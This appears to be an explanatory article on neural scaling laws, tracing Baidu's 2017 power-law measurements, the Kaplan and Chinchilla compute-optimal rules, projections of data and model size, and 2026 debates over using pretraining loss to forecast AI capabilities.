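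Leaving out embeddings changes the parameter counts of OpenAI's small models far more than those of its large ones. One of the smallest had 2 layers and a width of 128, which gives about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embeddings add another 6.4 million. In the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, they add only about 5%. From the small model to the large one, the count without embeddings grows 3,750-fold, while the full count grows only about 230-fold. A rule based on the count without embeddings will therefore exaggerate how quickly models should grow.

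Researchers outside OpenAI cannot refit the measurements from Kaplan et al. 2020 because, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, the raw data is not public. That paper had to use Porian and colleagues' runs as a stand-in.

If data grows as C^0.5, as the corrected rule says it should, the contradiction that worried Kaplan and colleagues nearly disappears. Under their data law, the loss can then fall as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the C^(−0.050) of their compute law. Their conjecture about the limits of text therefore depended heavily on the mistaken rule.

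### Compute-optimal training in 2025 and 2026

Chinchilla's rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Newer work supports increasing model size and training data at roughly the same rate, but not a universal ratio between them. Liu and Gore reanalysed the Chinchilla data and found that the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best amount of data as C^0.49, where C is training compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used different training text and measured an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as compute grew.

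Videau and colleagues at Meta argue that the ratio can drift. They found that the additive formula fits well in the middle of a set of experiments but poorly when a model is very large or very small for its data. Their formula keeps Chinchilla's separate exponents and constant, but raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a power k, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done. When k is 1, it reduces to Chinchilla's formula.

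In their two main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. They then predicted the results of runs with both larger models and more data than any in the fit. The average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on a public set. As compute increased, the best number of tokens per parameter fell in the public set and rose in their own, so the direction seems to depend on the data and the architecture. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the new formula did about as well as the old one. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separately reports that the coupled formula also extrapolated better to a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

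Many developers deliberately depart from the optimum of 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimizes the training loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a small model trained on far more text. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

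Baidu's original question is also relevant again, because computation has been growing faster than the supply of good text. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, held the data fixed and found that the best total model size keeps growing with the computing budget. They train on the same text many times, use much stronger weight decay for larger models and combine several networks into an ensemble. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, they extrapolate that the best total size is about 7,000 times the parameter count that Chinchilla's rule would give.

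That figure is far beyond anything they could test. The trend still matters for the Baidu result because Hestness and colleagues trained without weight decay. Their exponent of 0.69 describes how large a network should be when trained that way. With strong regularization and enough computation, the same data may support a much larger network.

### Who was first

Kaplan and colleagues describe the 2017 paper and a 2019 follow-up by some of its authors as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They also cite a similar formula by Rosenfeld and colleagues, and add that a version of it appeared after Kaplan's group had finished its own work.

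Baidu was first to show with one method that error follows a power law in data across several fields, and it also measured how model size should grow with data. Rosenfeld and colleagues put data and model size into one formula and sketched how to save computation. OpenAI contributed the measurements on transformers, the scaling law for computation and a worked-out rule for allocating a compute budget. The numbers in that rule turned out to be wrong, but it addressed the question that developers of large models most needed to answer.

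The argument over priority intensified after a November 2024 podcast in which Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now heads Anthropic, talked about his time at Baidu. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* recounts the debate. Amodei recalled noticing in late 2014 that speech recognition models improved with more data, larger networks and longer training. He says he didn't measure the pattern precisely then, and he credits the 2020 paper with first showing it. Andrew Ng, who led the Baidu laboratory, calls his team's result a precursor.

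Amodei's account gives the Baidu papers slightly too little credit. *Deep Speech 2*, on which he was the first-named author, had reported a power law for data alone by 2015, and Hestness et al. had tested the pattern in four fields by 2017.

Several people connect the Baidu and OpenAI groups. Gregory Diamos, one of the nine authors of the 2017 paper, came across code that Amodei had written at Stanford and pushed for Baidu to hire him, according to Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (2026) ("Baidu's fiercest former employee"). Amodei, who is not an author of the 2017 paper, provided guidance throughout the OpenAI project. Rewon Child, who had also worked at Baidu, helped write the transformer code for the 2020 study. After co-writing the 2017 paper, Heewoo Jun also moved from Baidu to OpenAI, where he co-wrote a follow-up study later in 2020 that looked for the same power laws in images, video and mathematics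 problems.

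## Using the curves to forecast progress

In 2017 Hestness and colleagues proposed using their curves to catch faulty training, compare model designs on small data sets, decide whether to collect more data, and plan hardware.

If error has followed a straight line through six subsets and the seventh model's error is well above it, the engineers have probably chosen a poor learning rate or too small a network. They should try to fix that before concluding that more data has stopped helping, although a curve nearing its irreducible error looks much the same.

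Comparing designs on small data saves computation. With a model-size exponent of 0.69, training a word model on 1% of the data takes about 1/2,400 of the computation per pass. But the ranking carries over to the full data set only if the designs have the same slope, and LSTMs and transformers may not. If the trailing design's exponent is steeper by 0.01, a 5% lead disappears once the data has grown about 170-fold.

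The paper also warns against testing ideas on data sets too small to reach the power-law region, because good and bad ideas give similar results on them. For ImageNet, this means fewer than about 25 pictures per class.

A company can also use the exponents to choose between buying data and looking for a better design. A design that lowers error by 10% does as much for a word model as training it on 4.9 times as much text. For a speech recognizer, the same improvement takes only 1.4 times as many recordings, so a company building one might reasonably buy the recordings instead.

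### Projecting the data and models that five tasks would need

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, three of the nine authors, soon used the curves to plan hardware. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), they collected target accuracies from experts and earlier studies, then calculated what reaching them would require.

| Task | Best error then | Target | Data needed | Parameters needed | Projected model | One pass on one chip |
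|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word models | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Character models | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 93 days |
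| Images | 19.4% top-1 error | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 84 days |

A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. At 3.37 nats per word, a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 3.4% (e^−3.37). At 2.48 nats, that probability is about 8.4%.

For word models the exponent is −0.066, so the calculation is:

data multiple = (3.37 / 2.48)^(1/0.066) ≈ 104

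According to the paper, the training set must grow by a factor of 100, from 768 million words to 77 billion. With a model-size exponent of 0.68, the model must grow by a factor of 100^0.68, or about 23, from roughly one billion parameters to 23.8 billion.

One training step on a batch of 128 text sequences would then require about 1,444 trillion operations. The authors assumed a chip similar to Nvidia's V100, running at 80% of its peak of 15.67 trillion operations per second, with unlimited memory. Each step would take 115 seconds, and a full pass over the data would take about 31,000 days, or 84 years.

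They did not expect anyone to train this way. They calculated that shrinking the inner dimension of the last hidden layer and running 2,048 chips in parallel would cut a pass to about a week, though the chips would then do useful arithmetic at only 14.5% of their peak rate. The original design also needed 272 gigabytes of memory, and the chip had 32. They therefore asked hardware makers for more memory and larger on-chip caches, while the industry was concentrating on faster arithmetic.

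The speech figures don't match the constants printed beside them. Cutting error from 9.5% to 4% with an exponent of −0.291 takes about 19 times as much data, not 33, and the model would then have to be about 5 times as large, not 6.6.

A bigger problem is that the forecasts leave out a constant for irreducible error. The language targets were close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of the lowest loss any predictor of English could reach. Suppose the true floor for word models were 2.0 nats, and the curve had the measured slope at a loss of 3.37. Reaching 2.48 would then take about 640 times the data instead of 100 times. If the floor were 2.48, no amount of data would be enough.

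### What happened to the projections

Language models quickly passed the projected sizes. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In 2022, Chinchilla had three times as many parameters as projected for the word model and was trained on about 18 times as many tokens as the projection had words.

Neither model can be used to test the projected loss, because both were transformers and the projection was for LSTMs. They also predicted tokens, which are often shorter than words, and trained on whole documents. The Billion Word data set consists of shuffled sentences, so a model can't use anything from earlier in a document. The projections were right that language would need far more data and computation than images or speech.

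In speech, OpenAI's Whisper (2022) trained on 680,000 hours of audio, including about 438,000 hours of English recordings with English transcripts. The English portion alone is roughly 37 times Baidu's 11,940 hours, slightly more than the printed projection. Whisper's largest version had 1.55 billion parameters, about twice the projected number. It got fewer than 3% of words wrong on the clean recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks. This appears better than the target of 4% of characters, though Baidu used different and possibly harder recordings. Whisper also trained on internet transcripts of mixed quality in many languages.

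Hestness et al. projected that image classifiers would reach 5% top-1 error on ImageNet with 103 million images and 732 million parameters. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai and colleagues at Google trained a model with nearly two billion parameters on about three billion images, then adapted it to ImageNet. Its top-1 error was still 9.55%.

This comparison is not a fair test of Baidu's curve, for two reasons. The extra images came from a different collection with automatically generated labels, whereas the curve predicts how error falls with more ImageNet pictures. The target was also unusually strict. The 2019 paper takes it from a 2015 study in which a trained person had an error of 5.1% on ImageNet with five guesses per picture. A top-1 error of 5%, which allows only one guess, is much harder to reach and may be impossible because of mistakes in ImageNet's own labels.

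### Citations and influence

Later forecasters cited the 2017 paper more often than they used its numbers. Sevilla and colleagues, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), cite it as one reason to treat training compute as a proxy for progress. Their main result, that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since around 2010, comes from their own database and does not depend on Baidu's exponents.

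In her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She needed to know how much data a network of a given size requires, the kind of relation Baidu had measured. She assumed that data grows as roughly the 0.8 power of the parameter count, so a network ten times larger needs 6.3 times the data. That is close to the 5.5 in OpenAI's overfitting rule. Baidu's word models imply a factor of 28, so Cotra's assumption does not reflect Baidu's measurements, though the report may owe something to Baidu's general idea.

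OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites the Baidu paper alongside later work for the idea that loss follows a power law. OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of its own code. The curve related loss to compute rather than data and included a constant for irreducible loss. This method is closer to that of OpenAI's earlier studies than to Baidu's. The clearest use of Baidu's exponents is still the group's own 2019 projections.

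### From loss to abilities

The GPT-4 report also shows why predicting a model's loss is not yet enough to predict what it can do. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its success on a set of programming problems, but only after leaving out the hardest ones. On a test of whether models judge a decision by its outcome, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

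Loss is an average over every token in a text, and many tokens are easy to predict, while a useful task may depend on a long chain of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time. So a small, smooth improvement can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, and the loss curve doesn't show where that will happen.

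OpenAI published a much longer record in November 2026, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The post reports "log-perplexity", which is the cross-entropy loss, not the logarithm of that loss.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI observed the link between 0.76 and mathematics after training the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which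 abilities would appear at which loss.

Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 OpenAI study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems by trying them and receiving rewards.

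*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its ability but not a maximum. Baidu's translation, image and speech models had no reinforcement learning stage and did the tasks they were trained for, so their validation error was a fairly direct measure of usefulness.

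### From data to dates

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models, all scored on the same held-out set of OpenAI's code. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

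A learning curve can't predict such a change, because it has no dates on it. To turn loss against data into loss against time, a forecaster also has to know how fast the data will grow and how fast better methods will lower the curve. If loss = a × m^b, then:

yearly fall in log(loss) = |b| × yearly rise in log(m) + yearly fall in log(a)

With an exponent of −0.1 and data that doubles every year, loss falls by about 7% a year. For the logarithm of the loss to fall seven times as fast, the data would have to grow 128-fold (2^7) every year, unless the offset a fell faster or the exponent changed. Growth in model size and compute adds further terms.

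Better data can move the curve even when the amount of data stays the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public data sets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed compute budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured efficiency with tests of ability rather than loss. Baidu held data quality fixed when it measured its curves.

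Other improvements may change the slope. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training methods that help little in small runs and more in large ones. Such methods make the curve steeper, so testing them on small data would understate their value.

The break in OpenAI's record may also have a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the null hypothesis to beat. It fits the flat stretch before the break. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, part of the recent rapid progress is catch-up and may not last.

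The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of trend. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the recent pace and almost three years at the earlier one. A forecaster can't determine from the power law which pace to assume.

Measurement could also account for part of the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 11% even though the model predicts the code equally well. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which the blog considers possible but doubtful. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small.

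Capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering.

OpenAI's record is therefore very weak evidence about the data exponent. A sevenfold acceleration is compatible with either a fixed exponent or a steeper one. Measuring an exponent requires several models trained on different amounts of the same data, with the method held constant. OpenAI's 13 models differ in design, data and size, and the chart gives their dates instead of their training data or compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against compute, but outsiders can't reliably estimate it. According to Faisal, Kaplan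 disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, far less than outsiders had estimated.

The irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is also unknown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the "unknown floor" among the measure's weaknesses in his post. If the floor were 0.5, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 37% of the reducible loss. If it were 0.7, the same fall would remove 71%, and the loss could not reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70.
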